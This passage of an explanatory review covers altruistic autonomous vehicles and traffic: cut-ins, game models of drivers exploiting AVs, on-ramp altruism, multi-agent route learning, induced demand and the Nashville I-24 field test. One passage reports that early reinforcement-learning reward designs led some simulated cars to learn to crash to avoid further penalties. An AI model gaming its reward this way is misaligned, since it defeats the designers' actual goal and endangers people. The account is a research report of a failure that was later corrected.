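The guarantee matters more when AVs can use only some of the roads. According to *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, if travel times are linear, separate altruists can then add up to 50 per cent to total travel time when they make up half of traffic, and up to 10 per cent when they make up 90 per cent of it. A controller that commits to the old routes adds nothing, whatever the share of AVs. In the earlier example with three parallel roads, it would leave the restricted vehicles on the road whose travel time depends on traffic, and every trip would still take an hour.

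This protection depends on knowing how traffic would flow without the AVs. Soon after they arrive, the controller can use records of the old routes. Years later, after the city has grown and opened new roads, the controller would have to estimate what human drivers would have done, and an error could make trips longer. The proof also compares settled traffic patterns, so it does not cover the days or weeks in which drivers adjust.

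Finding a plan that improves on the old routes can be difficult. Finding the best plan is NP-hard even on parallel roads with linear travel times, according to *TASR* (2024), which proposes a routing method that accounts for drivers' trust. *TASR* also argues against assuming that every human driver will ignore the controller. Some would accept a recommended route, so a controller could influence more vehicles than just the AVs.

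## How human drivers respond to vehicles that give way

In most of these simulations, human drivers follow a fixed formula. They treat an AV like any other car, and many of them cannot change lanes. Real drivers can move into the gap an AV leaves, or learn that it will always brake for them. Over months or years, they can change their routes or make more trips, and the AV's owner can switch off its altruistic behavior.

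### Cutting into the gap

An AV needs room in front of it to absorb a stop-and-go wave. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains an AV to save fuel in traffic simulated from speeds recorded on Interstate 24. The main term in the AV's reward is the average fuel use of the AV and the 24 vehicles behind it, so its own fuel use has a weight of 1/25 in that average. Smaller terms discourage harsh acceleration and very long or short gaps.

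The software makes the AV speed up only once the gap ahead reaches 120 metres or six seconds, whichever is longer. At 72 km/h, both limits come to 120 metres. A driver in the Intelligent Driver Model, with the values for German motorways, would keep about 36 metres at that speed, a difference that drivers stuck in the next lane can see.

To find out what happens when people use this space, the researchers added cut-ins modelled on data from the same motorway. They then simulated 200 vehicles behind each of six recorded cars. The table gives the rise in miles per gallon, compared with human traffic, for four of the recordings:

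| Recording | 10% AVs, no lane changes | 10% AVs, lane changes | 4% AVs, no lane changes | 4% AVs, lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (free-flowing) | 7.3% | 8.4% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 10.9% | 12.6% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 15.8% | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| 6 (most stop-and-go) | 29.0% | 18.6% | 20.0% | 15.4% |

Cut-ins reduced the fuel savings most in the traffic that most needed smoothing. They removed about a third of the savings on the sixth recording at a 10 per cent AV share, and half on the fifth at a 4 per cent share. The AVs still saved fuel in every case, and on the two smoothest-running recordings in the table they saved slightly more with lane changes than without.

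Cut-ins also have a benefit. These AVs, designed to save fuel, left long gaps that wasted road space and reduced the number of vehicles getting through per hour. Drivers who moved into the gaps recovered some of that loss, and throughput with AVs was highest when lane changes were allowed. On the sixth recording, with 4 per cent AVs and lane changes, throughput fell by only 5 per cent.

The AV's passengers lose little time when another driver cuts in. Once the AV has settled behind the newcomer at 72 km/h, it is about 41 metres, or 2 seconds, behind where it would otherwise have been. Ten cut-ins on a trip would delay it by 20 seconds, or less if it was keeping a longer gap than it needed. The cut-ins might annoy passengers out of proportion to the delay.

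### Why a second lane changes the results

The best-known objection to wave-damping AVs comes from a 2021 simulation by Cummins, Sun and Reynolds at the University of Western Australia. They studied FollowerStopper, a hand-written rule that leaves a larger gap ahead as a buffer, which Stern and colleagues had tested on their single-lane ring in Arizona. Their simulation first reproduced that experiment, then added more AVs and a second lane.

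The results were less positive with more than one lane than with a single lane. The University of Western Australia's *Driverless vehicles could create more traffic congestion* reports that human drivers cut in front of the AVs more often because the AVs leave a larger gap, and that these cut-ins set off new stop-and-go waves. Drivers can't cut in on a one-lane ring, so a test there leaves out one of the main ways the method can fail.

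Zhang and colleagues cite this work as a reason to doubt AVs on multi-lane roads, but their own AVs slightly raised outflow and roughly doubled average speed on a two-lane merge. The results are compatible because drivers change lanes for different reasons on the two roads.

At the merge, vehicles in the right lane have to yield to traffic from the ramp, while those in the left lane have the right of way. Drivers therefore leave the slow right lane, and their lane changes cause waves in the left one. Zhang and colleagues put AVs only in the right lane. The AVs reduced congestion there, which gave drivers less reason to move left, so they changed lanes less often. The ring has no ramp, so its drivers changed lanes mostly to gain speed or take a gap.

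The AVs also behaved differently. Zhang and colleagues' policy slows the AV when there is congestion ahead and opens gaps that help other cars merge, whereas FollowerStopper uses its gap to absorb changes in speed. On a ring, any wave that a cut-in causes also comes back round to the same drivers. Cummins himself warned that a ring is not equivalent to a straight road.

Neither study establishes what would happen on a busy motorway with AVs in every lane. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether any policy can reduce congestion from the left lane, and all their simulated drivers were equally aggressive.

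### A driver who knows the AV will brake

People may also cut in front of AVs more aggressively than they do in front of each other. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) models this as a Stackelberg game, like the one in which a planner commits its fleet's routes first. Here the human driver moves first and the vehicle in the next lane responds.

The driver gains from having more speed and open road, but pays a penalty for hard manoeuvres and for getting dangerously close to the other vehicle. The size of the last penalty depends on what the driver expects:

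- An AV will brake at once to restore a safe gap, so the danger lasts only a second or two.
- A human will hold their speed, so the danger continues for the whole 10 seconds that the driver plans ahead.

When Song solved the game numerically, the driver accepted gaps as small as 12 metres in front of an AV but needed about 23 metres in front of a human driver. If the gap was between those sizes, the driver took it in front of an AV, forcing the AV to brake, but did not take it in front of a human.

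To estimate the effect on traffic, Song assumes that lane changes make a road behave as if it were fuller than it is. If the real density is ρ, drivers choose the speed they would normally drive at a density of ρ(1 + ε), where ε measures the disruption. The part of ε due to forced cut-ins is proportional to

human share × AV share × (e^(−10λ) − e^(−30λ))

The expression in brackets is the fraction of gaps between 10 and 30 metres long, and λ rises with density. At 20 vehicles per kilometre, this fraction is about 29 per cent. The human and AV shares are multiplied because a forced cut-in requires a human to cut in and an AV to give way. Their product is largest when half the vehicles are AVs.

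In a simulation of a 2-kilometre road with lane changing along 500 metres of it, capacity fell from about 1,400 vehicles an hour with no AVs to 1,300 when AVs made up half the traffic. Capacity was lowest when around 45 per cent of vehicles were AVs, and exceeded that of all-human traffic only above 85 per cent. In heavy traffic, the queue also grew faster, reaching the start of the road after about 400 seconds instead of 600.

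The 7 per cent loss depends on the assumption that each forced cut-in disrupts traffic for 20 seconds. The loss is about 1 per cent if the disruption lasts 5 seconds and about 9 per cent if it lasts 25 seconds. Song has no measurements from real drivers to show which duration is right.

The comparison also favours human traffic because the simulation's formula counts forced cut-ins only in front of AVs. In the game, drivers also cut in front of one another when the gap is over 23 metres, which is less than the 30 metres that Song treats as enough for an ordinary lane change. The theoretical part of the paper includes a term for these cut-ins. With that term added, and using the game's gaps of 12 and 23 metres and a density of 20 vehicles per kilometre, the total disruption from cut-ins is about the same at a 50 per cent AV share as with no AVs. The total peaks at an AV share of roughly a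 quarter, where it is only about 11 per cent higher than in human traffic. Drivers would cut in front of AVs more often than they do in front of other humans, but there would be fewer human drivers to cut in.

Song suggests that AVs should sometimes refuse to let a driver in, or close the gap to less than 12 metres where cut-ins are common. At 60 km/h, a car covers 12 metres in 0.7 seconds. An AV that followed so closely would have almost no room to absorb a traffic wave, and it would make merging harder for drivers who need a gap. A better rule might distinguish between drivers who have to change lane and those who are only trying to get ahead, though an AV can't always detect the difference.

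### Do people take advantage of cooperative machines?

The game assumes that drivers know they can exploit an AV and are willing to. Psychologists have tested that willingness with games played for money. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had people play against either another person or an AI agent. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human, but they cooperated with it less. They cooperated less only when it served their own interests, and they felt guilty about exploiting people but not machines.

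In one of the games, the first player can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player can choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The game then ends, so the second player has no need to fear the other's response, and the choice shows how much the second player cares about treating the first fairly.

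*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) describes two cars approaching a stretch of road narrowed by a broken-down truck. Both can get through if they both slow down. A driver who expects the other to slow down can push on and save time, but if both push on, both have to stop. An AV that always slows down removes the other driver's risk of having to stop.

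In the same study, Karpus and colleagues compared how 600 people in Japan and 604 in the United States played the trust game or a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans. The Japanese participants cooperated equally with both, and felt much the same about exploiting either. This surprised the researchers, who had predicted that Japanese participants would exploit AI too, though perhaps less. How much drivers exploit AVs may therefore vary by country, so a policy that works in Japan might not work as well in the United States.

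The experiments do not measure driving. Each participant played once, online, for a small sum, and knew whether the other player was a machine. On the road, people may not recognise an AV, especially if it looks like an ordinary car. Drivers may also think of the passengers they delay by exploiting an AV, and feel some of the guilt that the American players did not feel towards a machine. But commuters meet AVs repeatedly and have many chances to learn that they give way.

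Ophelia Deroy, the senior author of the 2021 study, warns that AVs will cause jams of their own at the side of the road if nobody lets them join the traffic (*Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, a press release from her university, LMU Munich). A cautious AV waiting at a junction would then delay everyone behind it.

Evidence from robotaxis is limited. Chung and colleagues analysed lane changes around Waymo's AVs and found that the vehicles' interests conflicted in a minority of cases. This shows how often a driver has a reason to take advantage of someone, but not whether drivers treat AVs worse than human drivers. Testing that would require comparing the gaps the same drivers accept in front of AVs and in front of human drivers.

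### Altruism beside an on-ramp

Drivers can also cancel out an AV's altruism without noticing the AV. At a motorway on-ramp, a driver in the lane next to the ramp can stay in it and merge with the ramp traffic, or move over a lane to avoid the merge. *Employing Altruistic Vehicles at On-ramps to Improve the Social Traffic Conditions* (Li, Brown and Horowitz, 2021) treats this as a choice between two routes. The delay on each route rises in proportion to the number of drivers who choose it, and self-interested drivers switch until the two delays are equal.

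When everyone is self-interested, too few drivers bypass the merge at the on-ramps that Li and colleagues consider, partly because those who stay ignore the delay they add for vehicles on the ramp. In their worked example, 54 per cent of the drivers in the lane bypass, whereas 60.5 per cent would be best. Unlike these drivers, an altruistic AV gives a weight of β to the delay it adds for others.

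If 20 per cent of the vehicles in that lane are altruistic AVs, they will all bypass. That makes the bypass slower, so some self-interested drivers decide to stay, until those who still bypass make up only 34 per cent of the lane's traffic. The total is again 54 per cent, so the AVs do not reduce delay. They reduce it only if they make up more than 54 per cent of the lane's traffic, because then there are no self-interested drivers left on the bypass for them to replace.

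Once there are enough AVs, the share of vehicles that bypass is

(1 − β)/(1 + β) × 54% + 2β/(1 + β) × 60.5%

This formula gives the following results for the example:

| Weight on others (β) | Vehicles that bypass | Share of the possible saving achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 55.2% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 57.0% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 89% |
| 1 | 60.5% | 100% |

Full altruism is best in theory, but half as much works almost as well, because moving a few more vehicles barely changes the total delay when traffic is already close to the optimum.

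Even with full altruism, total delay in this example falls by slightly less than 1 per cent, but the changes for individual drivers are larger. Delay rises by about 11 per cent for vehicles that bypass and falls by about 12 per cent for those that stay and those on the ramp. Drivers who were already in the far lane are also delayed a little more, because more vehicles join them.

An AV can measure its own delay fairly easily, but it has to estimate the delay it causes others. Suppose the AVs' estimates lie between e₁ and e₂ times the true figure. Li and colleagues prove that, for on-ramps like the one in the example, the weight that gives the best result in the worst case is

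β = 1/√(e₁e₂)

An AV that tends to overestimate the delay it causes others should give that delay less weight (β) to compensate. If its estimates range from half to double the true delay, β should be 1. If they range from the true delay to four times as much, β should be 0.5.

In this model, AVs with exact estimates and a weight of up to 1 never increase total delay. Choosing a lane resembles choosing between parallel roads, where altruism is also safe. However, the model leaves out the disturbance that each lane change causes, which was the main problem on the two-lane ring.

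### Learning routes while drivers adapt

People have more time to respond when choosing routes. After a bad trip, a commuter can try another road the next day, and so can an AV that is still learning. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AVs learning at the same time could destabilise city traffic even if each one is only optimising for a quick trip.

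The study used the two-road network with 22 commuters described earlier, where the longer road has priority. Human drivers can settle into either of two patterns. The average trip takes 53 seconds if everyone takes the shorter road and 66 seconds if everyone takes the longer one. Nobody on the longer road gains by switching alone, because a car on the shorter road would have to wait for the others to pass.

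A single AV quickly learned to do what everyone else was doing. When 10 of the 22 vehicles learned at once, only two of seven standard algorithms found a stable solution, and both were versions of the same method, one with a shared critic during training and one without. With the other five, the AVs' choices were still close to random when training ended. Some algorithms began to fail with as few as three to five AVs.

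The researchers then let the human drivers adapt, by giving each a 10 per cent chance of switching route. The table shows average trips, in seconds, when traffic began in the better pattern:

| | Humans keep their routes: human trips | Humans keep their routes: all trips | Humans adapt: human trips | Humans adapt: all trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AVs | 53 | 53 | – | – |
| Shared critic | 51 | 54 | 78 | 72 |
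| No shared critic | 56 | 57 | 74 | 70 |
| Other five algorithms | 66–72 | 67–72 | 63–72 | 66–72 |

The two algorithms that had worked well now produced some of the worst results. They still settled into a stable pattern, but it was the slower one. Centralised versions of both did no better, and trips averaged 75 seconds from the same starting point.

It is unclear how much of this harm the AVs cause. Commuters normally change route to save time, so drivers who switch at random are not really adapting. On average, about one of the 12 human drivers would be on the longer road each day, and because that road has priority, even one car there can delay cars on the shorter one. Such drivers might disrupt the good pattern even without AVs. A network with only 22 vehicles also exaggerates the effect of each one.

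Training time is a more general problem. Each run lasted 8,000 simulated days, or about 22 years of daily commuting, and the two successful algorithms needed thousands of days to learn the better pattern. Cities are unlikely to let AVs experiment on their roads for that long.

Psarou and colleagues argue that no simulator reproduces human route choice well enough to train AVs fully before their release. Real commuters vary their departure times, stay at home some days and choose among an enormous number of routes. AVs trained on simplified drivers might have to learn again in real traffic.

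This retraining could be less disruptive than the experiment suggests. A company could update a few AVs at a time while the rest keep their routes, which would bring the problem closer to the easy case of a single AV. It could also use the marginal-cost reward, which helped AVs on the same network find the shorter road. But drivers would keep adapting after each update, so the company would need to check regularly whether its AVs still helped.

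### New trips on a faster road

Even if the AVs reduce delay for today's drivers, faster roads attract more traffic, which economists call induced demand. Some people who avoided rush hour start to travel in it, others switch from the train to the car or take a job further away, and firms send out more deliveries.

The main estimate comes from *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), a study of American cities by the economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner. They found that the distance people drive on a city's interstate highways rises almost exactly in proportion to the length of lanes. A city with 10 per cent more lane-kilometres has about 10 per cent more driving on them, so congestion stays roughly the same. The extra driving came from existing residents, commercial traffic and people who moved to the city.

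AVs that raise outflow have an effect similar to adding part of a lane. In Pigou's example, if 200 of 1,000 drivers are altruists, the trip on the narrow road falls from an hour to 48 minutes. If other people are willing to drive whenever the trip takes less than an hour, 200 of them will join the narrow road and bring its travel time back to an hour. The road network then carries 1,200 people instead of 1,000, but every trip takes as long as it did before the altruists switched roads.

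The new drivers benefit, or they would not make the trip, so the AVs' altruism still helps people. But a city that wanted shorter trips or less pollution would not get either, and might need tolls to keep the time savings. The new drivers could also undo the smoothing, because when AVs keep traffic just below the critical density, extra cars can push it above that density.

Duranton and Turner measured the effects of new roads over decades, so their estimate may not apply exactly to smoother traffic on existing roads. AVs could induce more driving than a new lane does, because passengers who can work or sleep mind a long trip less. They could induce less if they mostly make travel times steadier and save fuel, without making the average trip much faster.

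### Will owners accept slower trips?

All of this assumes that people will buy, or ride in, vehicles that sometimes put others first. The best-known evidence on this concerns crashes. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan surveyed Americans online about AVs that would sacrifice their own passengers to save more people. Participants approved of such AVs and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in one that always protected its passengers. They also opposed laws requiring AVs to make this sacrifice, and said such laws would make them less willing to buy an AV.

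People may be more willing to give up a few seconds than to risk their lives, and a randomly chosen altruistic AV in Ingolstadt lost only about 2 seconds. The 28-minute detour in the Braess example is a much larger sacrifice. A manufacturer could limit the detours its AVs take, as Islam and Li did, or pay passengers for the time they lose.

Owners may also judge an AV by what they see while riding in it. Someone who watches car after car move into the gap ahead may conclude that the AV is falling behind, even if each car delays it by 2 seconds and the smoother ride saves fuel. If the owner then selects a shorter following distance, traffic loses the buffer that the longer gap provided, however much weight the designers gave to other people's interests.

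## What tests on real roads have shown

Any gain in simulation needs to be tested with human drivers. Researchers have done this on a small closed track and, in 2022, with 100 cars in rush-hour traffic.

### One controlled car on a ring

Stern and colleagues put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track 260 metres around. In one car, a trained driver steered, and either the driver or software controlled the speed. The researchers told the other drivers to drive as if in rush hour, to catch up whenever a gap opened, and not to overtake. These instructions kept the other drivers from smoothing the traffic themselves, but may also have made stop-and-go waves more likely.

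The researchers designed the control rules by hand, without reinforcement learning. They gave the most successful rule, FollowerStopper, a desired speed U. The car drives at U unless it gets too close to the car ahead. What counts as too close depends on Δv, the speed at which it is closing in:

distance = x + Δv²/(2d)

The rule uses three such distances, with x set to 4.5, 5.25 and 6 metres and d to 1.5, 1 and 0.5 metres per second squared. They divide the gap into four ranges:

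| Gap when not closing in | Gap when closing at 3 m/s | Speed the software chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Over 6 m | Over 15 m | U |
| 5.25 to 6 m | 9.75 to 15 m | Between U and the speed of the car ahead |
| 4.5 to 5.25 m | 7.5 to 9.75 m | Between the speed of the car ahead and zero |
| Under 4.5 m | Under 7.5 m | Zero |

If U is close to the average speed of the traffic, the gap to the car ahead grows as that car leaves a wave and shrinks when it slows for the next one. The controlled car covers the same distance in the same time as the car ahead with hardly any braking, so the driver behind has little to react to.

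In the first experiment, a wave appeared after 79 seconds. At 126 seconds the researchers switched on FollowerStopper with U at 6.5 metres per second (23 km/h), and the wave weakened. They then raised U in steps. At 7.5 metres per second the car matched the average speed of traffic almost exactly, and the wave disappeared. At 8 metres per second the car was faster than the traffic, had to slow down repeatedly and set off a new wave. Lowering U damped that wave too, but waves returned once the driver took back control of the car's speed.

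Two more experiments used other methods. The table compares the period before control began, when traffic had a wave, to the best period under control. Speed variation is the standard deviation of all the cars' speeds.

| Control of the one car | Speed variation | Fuel use | Hard braking | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper, with U set from outside | −81% | −43% | −99% | +14.1% |
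| Trained driver, with U set from outside | −50% | −22% | −76% | +9.8% |
| Software using only the car's own measurements | −55% | −28% | −74% | −2.5% |

The trained driver used no automation, only a target speed from someone watching the track. The software in the last row set its target speed to the car's average over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap, and went up to 1 metre per second faster if the gap ahead grew too long. It needed no outside information, but traffic became slightly slower and a second wave formed before the software damped it.

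The evidence that one car can calm a wave is strong, because in two experiments the waves faded under control and came back when control ended. The evidence that it raises throughput is weaker, because the 14.1 per cent gain compares 47 seconds of traffic with a wave and the best 55 seconds of control. Averaged over the whole controlled period, throughput rose by about 5 per cent and fuel use fell by about a third. The highest throughput in that experiment, 2,133 vehicles an hour, came after control ended, while the wave was building again. Drivers may have got faster as they grew used to the track, and without a run of the same length under human control, the experiment can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of the controlled car.

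### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, a research consortium called CIRCLES put 100 cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Software controlled the cars' speed while people steered. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a central speed planner and a controller on board each car worked together to set the speed.

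The planner ran on a server and combined two sources of data. INRIX, a live traffic data company, supplied average speeds for stretches of road about half a mile long. These figures covered all lanes together and arrived about three minutes late. In three minutes, a wave moving backwards at 16 km/h travels 800 metres, so it could have left the stretch where the data placed it. The test cars also reported their own speed and position every second, with almost no delay, but only for their own locations.

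The planner used these data to estimate current traffic and set a target speed for each part of the road. A learned component lowered the targets ahead of congestion so that cars would approach it more gradually. Each car fetched its targets over the mobile phone network and decided for itself how to follow them.

This division of work proved useful when the planner's server had problems during the week. The server went offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday, and on Thursday it responded slowly or not at all. Each fault affected the whole fleet, as critics of central control would expect, but the cars could keep driving because their own cruise control still handled the distance to the vehicle ahead.

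### What the learned policy could sense and do

Lee and colleagues report that 97 of the 100 cars used a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy chose the speed and gap settings of the car's adaptive cruise control, and a small computer changed them by electronically pressing the buttons on the steering wheel. The three gap settings correspond to about 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the information the policy used. It received the car's own speed and recent accelerations, its current settings and the planner's target speed. At lower speeds it also received targets for points up to a kilometre ahead. It received a signal when there was a vehicle within about 80 metres in front, but not that vehicle's distance or speed. The researchers gave up these more detailed measurements so that the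 same policy could run on nearly 100 cars instead of a few.

Ordinary adaptive cruise control can amplify waves, which is a drawback for a policy that works through it. In the line of seven cars that Gunter and colleagues tested, a slowdown grew by about 23 per cent per car on average. Those were 2018 models, and the Nissan Rogues that made up most of the Nashville fleet may behave differently. But the basic design is the same, in that the system holds the set speed when the road ahead is clear and regulates the gap when following a slower vehicle. A policy that can change only the speed and gap settings has to smooth waves mainly by choosing a speed low enough that the car seldom needs to react to the one ahead.

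Jang and colleagues trained the policy much like the fuel-saving AVs described earlier, with 24 simulated human drivers behind the AV in traffic based on recordings from Interstate 24. At each step the policy earned

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v_target)² − c₃E − c₄P

Here a is the AV's acceleration, v is its speed and v_target is the planner's target speed. E is the average fuel use of the AV and the vehicles behind it, and P is 1 if the gap is too short or too long and 0 otherwise. The constants c₁ to c₄ are weights, and the paper doesn't give their values.

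The researchers arrived at this reward after several failures. Early versions counted only the AV's own fuel. Some simulated cars learned to crash to avoid further penalties, and others left enormous gaps. Even when the AV saved fuel, traffic as a whole did not. The researchers then counted the fuel of all 25 vehicles, and miles per gallon rose by 20 per cent across all of them and by 27 per cent for the AV. This supports an altruistic reward, but the same version also used a longer time horizon and more information about the car ahead, so the reward may not account for all of the improvement.

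Rewarding fuel savings can also make cars drive needlessly slowly. On a free-flowing road, one trained policy cut average speed by 28 to 34 per cent, because cars burn less fuel per mile at moderate speeds. The researchers restricted that policy to speeds below 60 mph and trained another for higher speeds. The table gives simulated results for the two policies combined, relative to human drivers, with AVs making up 4 per cent of traffic. The ranges cover two versions of the planner.

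| Simulated traffic | Miles per gallon | Throughput | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | +3% | +15% | +9% |
| Stop-and-go waves | +21% to +30% | +2% to +3% | −2% |
| Free-flowing | no change | +1% to +2% | no change |

The largest fuel saving came with slightly slower traffic. At the bottleneck, drivers saved much more time and very little fuel.

### How many of the vehicles were AVs

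The 100 test cars made up a small share of the traffic on a road that carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) expected AVs to make up 1 to 3 per cent of traffic. The test cars accounted for about 1 per cent of all data points recorded by the roadside cameras.

That 1 per cent is an average over both directions, from 6 to 10 in the morning, on all five days, including the Tuesday, when bad weather kept all but a few test cars off the road. The share must have been higher between 7 and 9 on the main test days, when most of the AVs were active, so 1 to 3 per cent is a reasonable estimate for those hours. Jang and colleagues also mention shares of 4 and 5 per cent, which are settings in their simulations.

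### What the cameras recorded

Along 4.2 miles of the test road, 276 cameras tracked every vehicle, not just the test cars, so the researchers could look for effects on other drivers. But they had no record of what the same traffic would have done without the AVs.

Comparing different days does not solve this. In Ji and colleagues' data from the same road shortly after the test, the number of waves differed by more than 70 per cent between two days a week apart. A difference that large could easily hide or imitate the effect of 100 cars. Jang and colleagues reject day-to-day comparison for this reason, though they also present some. They report that speeds varied less on the Friday, when the test cars ran the learned policy, than on the Monday, when they used ordinary cruise control, or the Tuesday, when almost no test cars were on the road. But the weather was bad on the Tuesday, and one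 day of each kind is weak evidence.

The main analysis by Jang and colleagues compares vehicles by how far they were behind the nearest active AV, using data from 7 to 9 a.m. on the Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. Vehicles close behind an AV drove more slowly on average than those further back, varied their speed less, and used less fuel. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the AVs smoothed traffic.

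Part of this pattern could appear even if the AVs had no effect on traffic. Suppose one vehicle in 50 is an AV. The AVs in a lane are then 2.5 kilometres apart in light traffic, with 20 vehicles per kilometre, and about 830 metres apart in dense traffic, with 60 per kilometre. Vehicles far behind any AV are therefore mostly in light, fast traffic, so average speed would rise with distance from an AV.

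The fuel result is also limited because it is based on fuel burned per second, not per kilometre. A slow car usually burns less per second than a fast one but takes longer to finish its trip. Lower consumption close behind an AV might therefore mean only that the traffic there was slower.

A narrower comparison by Jang and colleagues avoids some of these difficulties. It used one hour of data from the Friday and included only vehicles travelling below 23 metres per second (83 km/h), which leaves out most free-flowing traffic. They measured how widely the combinations of speed and acceleration were spread, using the determinant of the covariance matrix. The determinant was 10.23 for vehicles within 300 metres behind an AV and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. The area that the data cover grows with the square root of the determinant, so it was about 16 per cent smaller close to the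 AVs. This fits a smoothing effect, but it comes from one hour of traffic, and differences in density could still explain some of the gap.

The full results appeared in a set of journal articles in 2025. One of them, *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, states that the experiment aimed to reduce congestion. But the published analysis by Jang and colleagues measures speed, acceleration and fuel use, and does not estimate how much time drivers saved. Travel time is difficult to estimate from the camera data because the average recorded track covers only 311 metres before the system loses the vehicle.

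### One car in one lane

The clearest result of the week came from a single Toyota RAV4. Hayat and colleagues ran it in one of the four westbound lanes between 8 and 9 a.m. on the Wednesday, using a controller designed from mathematical models of traffic. Unlike in most of the fleet, the software in this car could read the distance to the vehicle ahead and directly control acceleration and braking.

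The controller calculates three accelerations and uses the lowest. One keeps the car below the highest speed from which it could still stop if the driver ahead braked as hard as possible:

v_safe = √( 2b × [ h − s₀ + u²/(2c) ] )

Here h is the gap, s₀ is a safety distance, u is the speed of the car ahead, and b and c are the maximum braking rates of the AV and the car ahead. For example, v_safe is 20.6 metres per second (74 km/h) when the gap is 24 metres, the safety distance is 4 metres, the car ahead is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and both vehicles can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared.

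Another acceleration brings the car towards a target speed, which the central planner sets when one is available. Otherwise the controller averages the speed of the car ahead over roughly the length of one wave and adds a little if the gap has grown too long, much as the self-contained software did on the ring. The remaining acceleration is based on a prediction of what the car ahead will do, so the AV brakes early and as gently as safety allows when that car slows.

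Speed variance was 50 per cent lower over the 1.4 kilometres behind the AV than in the traffic in front of it. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation, which was the measure used on the ring, was about 29 per cent lower. The best result on the ring was a fall of 81 per cent. The effect was strongest 200 to 400 metres behind the AV, and waves began to reappear at about 600 metres.

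At 40 vehicles per kilometre, that 600-metre stretch of one lane holds 24 vehicles, so keeping the whole lane smooth would take roughly one AV in every 25 vehicles, or 4 per cent, if the AVs were evenly spaced. The Nashville fleet was probably below that share, which may be one reason its overall effect is hard to detect.

Comparing traffic ahead of a car with traffic behind it at nearly the same time rules out differences between days, but not every other explanation. Waves grow and fade on their own as they travel, so traffic behind the AV may have been calmer by chance. Hayat and colleagues also point to the lanes beside the AV, where the same smoothing was not visible. Repeating the run on many mornings, sometimes with the controller switched off, would show how often such a difference occurs without it.

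### Smoother traffic and shorter trips

These tests give much stronger evidence of smoother traffic than of reduced delay. A car that drives steadily at 40 km/h uses less fuel and gives a more comfortable ride than one that spends half its time at 20 km/h and half at 60 km/h, but both arrive at the same time. Smoothing gets people home sooner only if it also lets more vehicles through or raises the average speed.

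Benjamin Seibold, a leader of the Nashville project, made the same distinction soon after the test. "These vehicles will not eliminate congestion," he said in Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), but he expected them to bring steadier rides, lower fuel use and cleaner air for everyone on the road.

*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) later estimated how large those benefits could be on the same road. It used more than 500,000 vehicle tracks recorded over 40 days and calculated the emissions of smoother versions of the same trips. Each smoothed vehicle had to stay within a tenth of a mile (160 metres) of the one ahead, because other drivers would probably fill a longer gap. Calculated carbon dioxide emissions fell by 10 to 14 per cent, depending on the lane, and nitrogen oxides by 29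 to 36 per cent.

Carbon dioxide emissions are nearly proportional to fuel use, so the possible fuel saving is also about 10 to 14 per cent. That would be worthwhile, but it is at most a third of the 43 per cent saved in the best minute on the ring. The estimate also assumes ideal smoothing, and no fleet has yet demonstrated such a saving in traffic.

Measuring the fleet's effect on delay would need a different test. Researchers could randomly switch the fleet's control on or off for periods of perhaps half an hour, over many mornings, and compare how long all vehicles took to travel the whole stretch. They would also have to count vehicles queueing to join the road.

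### Robotaxis and other cars already on the road

Robotaxis drive in ordinary traffic every day, so they could provide evidence that week-long tests cannot, but the available studies mostly describe how individual vehicles behave. Chung and colleagues analyzed lane changes around Waymo's cars, and Lyu and colleagues estimated following distances, but neither study directly measured how AVs changed the traffic around them. A direct measurement would compare the same streets with and without the AVs.

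Robotaxis also affect traffic in ways other than their following distance. They drive empty between trips and stop at the kerb to pick people up, and both can add to congestion however smoothly they drive. To measure the overall effect, a city would have to count these along with any waves the cars absorb.

There is no clear public evidence that any robotaxi company trains its cars to reduce delay for other traffic. Lee and colleagues note that the driver-assistance systems now on sale, including adaptive cruise control, focus mainly on safety and comfort. The Nashville fleet did have a goal that included the traffic around it, but only for a week. Most of the cars were standard models and later went back to the manufacturer.
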